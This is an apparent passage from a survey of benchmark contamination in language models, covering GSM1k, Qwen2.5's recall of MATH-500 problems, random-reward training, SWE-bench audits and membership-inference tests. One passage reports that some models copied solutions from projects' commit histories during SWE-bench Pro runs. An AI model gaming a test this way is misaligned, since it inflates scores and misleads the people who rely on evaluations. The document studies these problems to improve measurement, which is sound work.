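Zhang and colleagues tested several dozen models, querying the commercial ones between April and July 2024. These models are now old, so the results may not describe current models, but the pattern is still instructive. The last column gives the loss with a different prompt, which I explain below the table.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Loss in points | Loss with other prompt |
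|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

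The standard prompt puts five solved GSM8K problems before each question. The other prompt uses examples from elsewhere and asks for the answer in slightly different words. Switching prompts changed some losses by several points. For a model that gets about half the problems right, a loss of up to four points could also be chance. The results for whole model families are more reliable. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model, whatever its size, did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues also found large losses among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard.

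Even the models whose scores dropped most could solve new problems. Phi-2's GSM8K score was somewhat too high, since it scored about six points lower on GSM1k, but it still got just over half of the new problems right. That was close to the 54% scored by Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

To find out whether memorization caused the losses, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model made the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models usually give a higher probability to text they have trained on, and several statistical tests of exposure rely on this. Across models, the rank correlation between this probability and the loss was 0.36, so the two were related, but only loosely. Math-Shepherd, for example, had one of the largest losses but gave the test text a fairly low probability. It had trained with a reward model, a second network that grades solutions, and Zhang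 and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models lost almost nothing.

Contamination therefore explains only some of the losses. A developer who collects training problems in the style of GSM8K, or picks the model version that scores best on it, will also raise the GSM8K score above the GSM1k score, even if the model never saw a test answer.

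The strongest models may have lost so little because their developers removed the test from their data more carefully, or because the models solve school problems so reliably that having seen them adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because they judged Mistral Large the only Mistral model without signs of a loss, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. This is suggestive, though one small Mistral model also lost less than a point. GPT-4o also had little room to benefit from memory. It solved 92.9% of the new problems, so remembering all the old ones perfectly could have added at most about seven points. Claude 3 Opus had 18 points of room and still showed no gain.

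Researchers can use a matched test set to check whether models have memorized a public test only while the matched set stays out of training data. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private but committed to releasing it by June 2025, so later models may have been trained on it.

### Giving a model the first part of a problem

Writing a matched test is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is a recall query, a prompt that withholds the information needed to work out an answer, so a correct reply suggests that the model remembered it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues used recall queries on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that were unusually good at mathematics for their size. They gave the model only the beginning of each problem and let it continue. They then checked whether the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word and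 whether it contained the right answer.

MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition-style problems, includes the question "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the words before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, reasoned through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

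Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this for any of the LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. These results are very hard to explain unless Qwen2.5 trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on six tests. Its accuracy figures are averages over 16 attempts at each problem.

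| Test | Completed word for word from first 60% | Correct answers, whole problem | Correct answers, first 40% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 68.5% | 31.0% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 49.5% | 37.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 11.4% | 1.8% |

On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American contest with 30 problems a year, the model answered 18.3% correctly when given the whole problem and 14.2% when given less than half. Most of that score seems not to depend on reading the full question. On the 2025 problems, accuracy fell from 6.9% to zero when the model saw only the first 40%. Thirty problems is a small sample, and one year's contest may be harder than another's, but memory very probably raised the 2024 score. A public test isn't necessarily memorized, though. The model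 could complete almost none of Minerva Math, which had been in use since 2022.

The results of a completion test depend on how much of each problem the model is shown. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the remaining text exactly for five of the 30 problems and Llama 3.1 did so for three, though the contest took place after both models came out. Contest problems often end in stock phrases, which a model can guess. Showing only the first 60% or 40% leaves much less room for that.

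The answers are also weaker evidence than the completions. Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each, with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 2.4%. But that version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same set-up, so we can learn little from its low score on partial ones. The version that Meta had trained to follow instructions answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the partial ones. Apparently, even a model that rarely recites the question can guess or remember some answers.

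A model can have a low completion rate even if it was trained on the test problems. Wu and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3, the next generation. Given the first 60% of each problem, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of MATH-500, but the post-trained version completed only 7.4%. Post-training evidently makes a model less likely to continue a text, but it seems unlikely to have erased the problems from the model's memory. Outsiders usually have access only to the post-trained versions of commercial models, so this kind of test could easily fail to detect problems that were in their training data.

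For multiple-choice tests, researchers can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes a version of this on 513 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The researchers flagged a question if a model reproduced at least half the words of a hidden wrong option, or supplied a single word removed from the question. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions across six models. This figure may overstate how many questions the models had seen, because a good reader can often fill in a missing word without having seen the text.

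New questions provide a baseline for such guesses. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had AI systems write 1,854 questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess hidden wrong options in these questions and in three older public tests. All three models succeeded far less often on the new questions, which supports the method, but they still succeeded sometimes. Islam and colleagues think that some sets of options follow a pattern that lets a model infer the missing one. Only success above the rate on new questions is therefore evidence of memory, and there is no such baseline for the 72.5%.

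### Gains from random rewards

The MATH-500 results changed how researchers interpreted a surprising 2025 finding about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Several groups reported that Qwen2.5 improved almost as much when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the original gains on MATH-500 as 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. At first glance, this suggested that random rewards could teach a model mathematics, or at least bring out reasoning it already had.

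Wu and colleagues suggested instead that training had made the model better at retrieving answers it had memorized. To test this on problems Qwen2.5 couldn't have seen, they wrote a program that combines random whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes into calculations of one to 20 steps. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems at a time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no improvement. When they rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed.

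They also proposed a mechanism. The training method caps how far one update can change the probability of each word fragment, typically at 20% up or down. A fragment with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4. For a fragment at 0.85, the upper cap is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower cap has any effect. Random pushes in both directions therefore add up to a slight upward drift for fragments that were already very likely. These include the fragments of any answer the model has memorized, so the drift strengthens memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that such training switches a model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

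However, the experiment on random calculations doesn't isolate memory as well as GSM1k does. Long decimal arithmetic is a different task from solving a competition problem, and Wu and colleagues had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that gives partial credit for close answers. The difference between the two results could come from the task as well as from contamination.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) object more directly in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived limits on the size of the drift and concluded that it is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. Random rewards also improved Llama models and QwQ, another model family, in their experiments, and they argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo-2, an open model, on prompts containing only random tokens and an instruction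 to solve the math problem and show its reasoning. Random rewards raised its accuracy on separate test problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Since the model saw no real problems during this training, it presumably learned to respond to the instruction in a useful way, but it may still have seen the test problems in pretraining.

Something similar probably happened with Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat format and 72.2% without it. The 21.6-point difference is about as large as the whole gain reported for random rewards. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting used to the format, which allowed its existing ability and its memory of the problems to show in the score.

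Gupta and Joshi treat the cause as unsettled as of October 2026. Whatever the cause, a 20-point gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is no longer good evidence by itself that the training method taught the model to reason, since the model can recite half the test and gains nearly as much from a change of prompt.

### Rewording the questions

If a model relies on having seen a question, rewording the question might disrupt the model's memory without changing the knowledge needed to answer it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports such a test on 100 MMLU questions, about 17 from each of six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of every question. One was a paraphrase, and the other also replaced the names of key people or things with descriptions, so that a reader has to work out who or what the question is about.

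Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions, a total drop of 7.0 points. It fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics but by only 2.1 in history. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each lost 14.6 points. The researchers conclude that a meaningful part of MMLU performance comes from familiarity with the wording.

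Rewording can also make a question harder, and this study can't separate the two effects. Working out what a description refers to is an extra step, and a model can get it wrong even if it has never seen the original. Law is especially hard to paraphrase because legal terms have exact meanings, and a near-synonym may change the right answer. The subject has about 17 questions, so a fall of 19.8 points is only three or four questions per model, and a few clumsy rewrites could cause it. Zhang and colleagues had people solve both sets of problems to check that they were equally hard, but nobody did this for the reworded questions.

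GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored no lower on those with descriptions and 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases. Perhaps it relies less on memory than the other models, but it may simply handle its own phrasing more easily.

The researchers' main reply is that accuracy fell most in the subjects whose questions they had found most often on the web, but the match is loose. They had searched for only nine questions per subject, and their evidence for law is a high contamination rate in professional accounting. Science and mathematics were the most contaminated group, at 18.1%, yet accuracy in mathematics fell only 5.1 points. Some of the numbers also look wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original four-option questions, which is barely better than guessing and probably reflects a fault in collecting its answers. The average for the original questions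 is 61.5% across models but 66.0% across subjects, too large a difference for subjects of nearly equal size.

The 7.0 points are therefore best read as a drop in accuracy after rewording, with familiarity accounting for an unknown part of it. A better design would also reword questions that the models can't have seen. If accuracy on those also fell by 7 points, the new wording would explain the drop, but if it held steady, familiarity would be the more likely cause.

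### Tests that researchers keep renewing

GSM1k was a one-time replacement, useful only for a limited time. A renewed test gets new questions regularly, so that some are always written after a model's training cutoff. LiveBench does this by collecting recently released questions. *MathArena* (2025) describes a test that takes its problems from human mathematics competitions, whose organizers write new ones every year. It evaluates more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. It reports that models had become much better at mathematics and that contamination had affected scores on earlier tests.

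Testing a model on a competition's problems soon after the competition gives a score that depends little, if at all, on memory of those problems. A renewed test of this kind is therefore the better way to measure how well a model does on new problems. It doesn't measure the familiarity gap, because nobody has matched the new problems to the old ones for difficulty, so a matched set like GSM1k is better for measuring how far the old score was inflated.

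Models can also become familiar with new questions quickly. Xu and colleagues found copies of a few AIME 2024 problems on the web within a year of the contest. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the 30 problems, it completed the text of six. A score on a test with new questions is therefore uncontaminated only for models whose training ended before the questions appeared.

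*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses newly published text instead of test questions. It measures how well 80 open models predicted 7,000 pieces of text published in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a compression program needs to store it, so the score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average, 6.00%, among the 25 popular models the paper highlights. Models that compressed new technical text well also tended to score higher on MMLU, which suggests that MMLU scores still reflect some ability that carries over to new material, despite any contamination.

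Recently written text can still repeat older content, though. Gemma 4 31B compressed the new C++ code to 3.16% of its size and the new English fiction to 9.17%. Code is more regular than prose, but programmers also copy much of it from older programs. Tan and colleagues removed near-duplicates within their collection, and they point out that a recent publication date alone doesn't make a test clean.

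Mathematics problems have the same weakness. A contest problem may be a known one with different numbers, or may be solvable with the same trick as a textbook problem. A model can learn the solution from a training item that shares no wording with the test (a semantic duplicate). Generating problems by program guarantees new numbers but makes the resemblance stronger. Zhang and colleagues decided against generating GSM1k this way because a template produces only variations on one problem. However, their writers worked from three GSM8K examples at a time, and people could barely tell the two sets apart.

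That similarity made GSM1k a fair comparison, but it also limits what we can conclude from the scores. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems without access to their answers, but it had almost certainly been trained on a vast number of worked problems about shopping, wages and travel times. Its score is good evidence of how well it would do on other new school word problems, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do on a kind of mathematical question that nobody has worked through in print.

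## SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose answers models could recite

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software, and it grades a model by running its code. Every task still has a written answer, because the tasks come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public.

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each issue had a fix that the project had accepted, along with new tests. OpenAI then had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, which it released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

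A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, but not the tests. Its change passes only if the tests that failed because of the bug now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

The human fix makes the task checkable because it shows that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. But the fix also became part of the project, so every later copy contains it unless somebody rewrote that part. Release notes and discussions often describe it too. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, searched The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, for the fixes from SWE-bench Verified and five similar benchmarks, and found about 70% of them. Models have also had a long time to learn the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*,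 half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### Tasks that should have been nearly impossible

By early 2026 progress on the test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

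They found material flaws in 82 of these tasks, which is 59.4% of them and 16.4% of the full test. The rate is probably much lower among the other 362 tasks, because o3 solved those consistently.

In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task is to make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type information in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't describe. The issue for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the accepted change fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

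GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Solving such a task can be a sign that the model saw the answer in training. If the solution requires a specific name that nothing in the issue or the code suggests, a model that supplies the name probably remembers it.

The clearest example is the Django task django-14725. Its hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It also noted that the provided code might predate the parameter, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django 4.1 did introduce the parameter, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

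GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's public documentation without seeing SWE-bench. A programmer who had used Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage. But the score is still less informative about new work, because there are no release notes to remember for a feature that nobody has written yet.

Solving a nearly impossible task doesn't prove that a model memorized the answer, though. OpenAI accepts that a model might produce the name `get_annotation` without having seen it, and projects often follow naming conventions that a model can infer from the surrounding code. Some of the 31 solutions may therefore be good guesses, and OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them.

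### Getting models to recite the fixes

OpenAI next looked for exposure in its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's label, description, fix and tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added to the conversation, on a scale from none to strong. When the rating was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

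All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks, and the most convincing published example is from Gemini. Given only a task's label, Gemini produced the substance of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 had more help because its prompt included part of the task description. OpenAI says the model reproduced the exact fix. The two lines it added match the human ones, but it put them too early, before the code that looks for a username in a second place. A good programmer could also have guessed much of this change from the hint.

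Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the human fix deleted those lines, so they belong to the old code that the test gives every model. The quotation is good evidence that Claude was trained on Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

OpenAI didn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Their experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted any correct details it gave before seeing them. Every model they tested showed clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specifics of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

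In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and an issue, then asked them to guess which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On issues from seven other popular projects, no model was right much more than half the time. The models also did worse on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, which suggests that they knew both the particular issues and the layout of the code.

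Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the code just before each change and had them continue it, much like the partial-prompt tests on mathematics problems. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. Some of these matches could be guesses, because many of the fixes are short. Brand and Denain report that the quickest fixes change five lines on average. The result also has no baseline from new tasks to show how often models match by guessing.

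### How many points came from exposure

The audit therefore shows that models had seen some of the answers and that this very probably helped them on some tasks. It doesn't measure how much this exposure raised their overall scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are 6.2% of the test, so if GPT-5.2 solved them from memory alone, they added about six points to its score. The total effect of memory would be smaller if the model guessed some of those answers, or larger if memory also helped with ordinary tasks.

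Wu and colleagues tried to measure the effect by removing the tasks that a model had probably seen. They first tested whether the model could complete rare, repeated strings from a project's code. Success suggests that the model had trained on that project. Then they checked whether the task's fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. If both were true, they counted the task as contaminated.

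For most of the ten best systems on the leaderboard as of October 2025, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The top system's score fell from 78.8% on all tasks to 74.7% on the remaining ones. Scores for the ten systems fell by about 4 to 8 points.

However, each drop is partly due to the remaining tasks being harder. About 15% of the 174 remaining tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full test. Reweighting them to match the full test's mix of completion times shrinks the top system's drop from 4.1 points to 1.2, and the largest of the ten drops from 8.3 to 5.3.

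Even these adjusted figures are uncertain. Programmers later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of the remaining tasks, and such tasks may be unusual in other ways. Models may also have seen those fixes in older copies of the code. In the same study, the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for the best 2025 system. This result is hard to interpret because newer models may depend less on memory, or they may have learned more of the supposedly clean tasks.

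Chen and colleagues kept all the tasks but disguised the code. They consistently replaced the project's own names with other plausible ones. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered parts of the relevant files and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Software translated the names back before grading so that the original tests could still be used.

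| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure, so its drop isn't directly comparable with the others. For the other three models, most of the drop came from the new names. Rewording the issue by itself didn't lower the scores of the two GPT models, and it lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

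New names could also make the code harder to follow, so the researchers applied the same disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the new names alone didn't make the tasks harder, but if the model's successes had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have lost only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small. The step counts are more informative, since the disguise raised the number of steps the model took by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

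The disguise mainly removes a model's familiarity with a project, which is different from having memorized a fix. That familiarity helps someone who wants help with Django, so the loss of 6 to 14 points overstates how inflated the original score is for them. The disguised score is probably the better guide for a company whose private code was not in any model's training data, though a famous project may still be familiar to a model under its new names.

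### Why a score near 80% is hard to interpret

Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while exposure to the answers raises them. Suppose a model can pass the 82 flawed tasks only by remembering the answers, and the other 418 tasks are fair. A model that scores 80% has passed 400 tasks. If none of those are flawed, it solved 96% of the fair tasks. If they include 31 flawed tasks that it remembered, it solved 88% of the fair ones. The score is the same in both cases, but the second model fails nearly three times as many fair tasks.

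Tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a finding that, on average, 7.8% of the passing fixes from three systems were wrong.

On the same assumption, a model with no memory of the tasks couldn't score above 83.6%. But a table compiled by R&D World (2026) from companies' own documents gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a score of 95.5%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least 59 of the 82 flawed ones. The score alone can't show whether the model remembered the missing details or inferred them from the surrounding code, which may have been possible because OpenAI's category included extremely difficult tasks as well as impossible ones. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole test was invalid, so OpenAI's reviewers may have underestimated what a strong model could work out.

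### SWE-bench Pro and the tests that followed

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder signs that models had been exposed to SWE-bench Pro, and no model recited a complete fix.

In R&D World's figures, Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, 15 points below its score on Verified, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, 19 points below. These differences don't measure how much the Verified scores are inflated, because Pro's longer tasks are probably also harder.

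Pro also had many flawed tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken overall. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, a problem the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Pro's flaws therefore both lower and raise scores. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

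The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. Copying raises a score much as memorization does, but the model finds the answer during the test, so a later training cutoff or cleaner training data wouldn't prevent it.

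Developers have responded in different ways. Anthropic still reported scores on Verified and Pro in mid-2026. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening both tests for signs of memorization and excluding the flagged tasks from the headline results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes neither test in its results table. Its coding tests include Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the model scored 57.9%, DeepSWE v1.1 (74.1%), two versions of FrontierCode 1.1 and a private set of database migration tasks (63.9%).

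The announcement also describes a check for exposure in computer security. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because models might have read about those vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second version from ones dated June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so GPT-6 Astra's 61-point drop doesn't show how much it relied on memory. But the 39% is better evidence than the 100% of how it would do on a vulnerability that nobody has written about.

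## Statistical tests of whether a model has seen a text

Reciting a bug fix or the second half of a contest problem is good evidence that a model trained on the text. But models can't recite most of their training data, so researchers have looked for fainter traces, such as unusually high probabilities for a text's words, or a higher probability for a test's questions in their original order than in other orders. These methods require access to the model but not to its training data. Most work much less well than early results suggested.

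### How much text a model can recite

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define text as memorized if a model can complete it. A string is extractable with k tokens (words or word fragments) of context if it directly follows some sequence of k tokens in the training data, and the model produces it exactly when given that sequence. The model must always choose its most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

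Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on passages from their training data, an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models rarely completed passages that the Pile contained only a few times, but the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Longer prompts also raised the rate, from 33% after 50 tokens of context to 65% after 450 for the 6-billion-parameter model.

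Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many heavily repeated passages in the sample, so these rates are far above the rate for the Pile as a whole, which they put at 1% or more for the largest model. To find out how much a model could guess, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its completions came from memory.

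Prompt length makes it harder to check a test for contamination. Many test questions are only a few dozen words long, so a model may fail to complete one it has seen because the prompt was too short.

### Scores based on a model's probabilities

Membership inference tries to tell whether a text was in the training data from the probabilities that a model gives its tokens, so it may work even when the model can't recite the text. Let p_t be the probability the model gives to token number t, given all the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, the simplest score is the average loss:

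loss = −(1/T) · (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_T)

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss suggests exposure. But predictable text has a low loss even if the model never saw it. One correction is to divide by the text's length after compression with zlib, a standard compression program:

zlib ratio = loss / compressed length

One test divides a model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. Repetitive text has low loss, but it also compresses well, which raises the ratio and partly cancels the effect of the low loss. Researchers used this ratio to check whether models had memorized BrainBench, a test of predicting neuroscience results.

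Another correction, Min-K% Prob, comes from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It ignores the easy tokens and averages only over the k% with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K% = average of −ln p_t over the least probable k% of tokens

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The table compares two invented texts of five tokens each, with k set to 20, so Min-K% uses only the least probable token. For every score, a lower value suggests exposure.

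| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Compressed length | 30 bytes | 20 bytes |
| Loss | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| zlib ratio | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Min-20% | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Loss suggests that the model probably saw B, while the other two scores point to A. B could be a stock sentence with one unexpected name, and any model would predict the rest of it well.

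### Results close to chance

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested these three scores and two others on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took the seen texts from the Pile's training portion and the unseen ones from its test portion, so both groups had the same sources and dates. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a score rates a random seen text as more likely to have been seen than a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

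For the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text, loss had an AUC of 0.516, Min-K% 0.517 and the zlib ratio 0.524. The best method, which subtracts a second model's loss from the first model's, reached 0.579. No score exceeded 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons why these tests poorly separate seen texts from unseen ones. First, developers usually train a large model on their data only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. AUC rose for models that had made more passes over the data. Second, seen and unseen texts overlap. In the average unseen Wikipedia article, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data.

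Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7, but many of them used a text's date to decide whether a model had seen it. Duan and colleagues tried this too, replacing the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles created in August 2023 or later, while the seen texts dated from before March 2020. For the same 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.517 to 0.719 for Min-K% and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the two-model comparison. The scores partly reflected new names, events and vocabulary in the later articles.

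*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports the same pattern for WikiMIA, the date-based set of Wikipedia texts on which researchers first tested Min-K%. Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.7 on WikiMIA but close to 0.5 on randomly divided Wikipedia text. Duan and colleagues couldn't recreate the earlier experiments exactly, so dates may not explain all of the earlier success. Researchers still use date-based sets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) says that an updated version of WikiMIA probably has the same flaw, and *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a new score on both WikiMIA and the matched data from Duan and colleagues.

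Confusing a text's date with whether the model has seen it could mislead someone checking a new test. A score that depends on recent wording would classify a newly written question as unseen even if its answer had been in print for decades.

Small changes in wording also make it harder to detect that a model has seen a text. Duan and colleagues set the threshold for the two-model comparison so that it wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts. When they replaced one token in each seen text with a random token, the comparison flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with ones of similar meaning, it flagged 4% to 8%. These scores would therefore probably miss a lightly edited copy of a test question, even though a model would learn the same answer from it.

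### The order of a test's questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) looks for a different trace, the order of a test's questions. Public tests usually list their questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The method requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely before publication, as when the test's makers shuffled them. A model that never trained on the file should then not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

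The basic test has four steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions at random and compute the log probability again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are m shuffled versions.
4. Count the number b of shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one.

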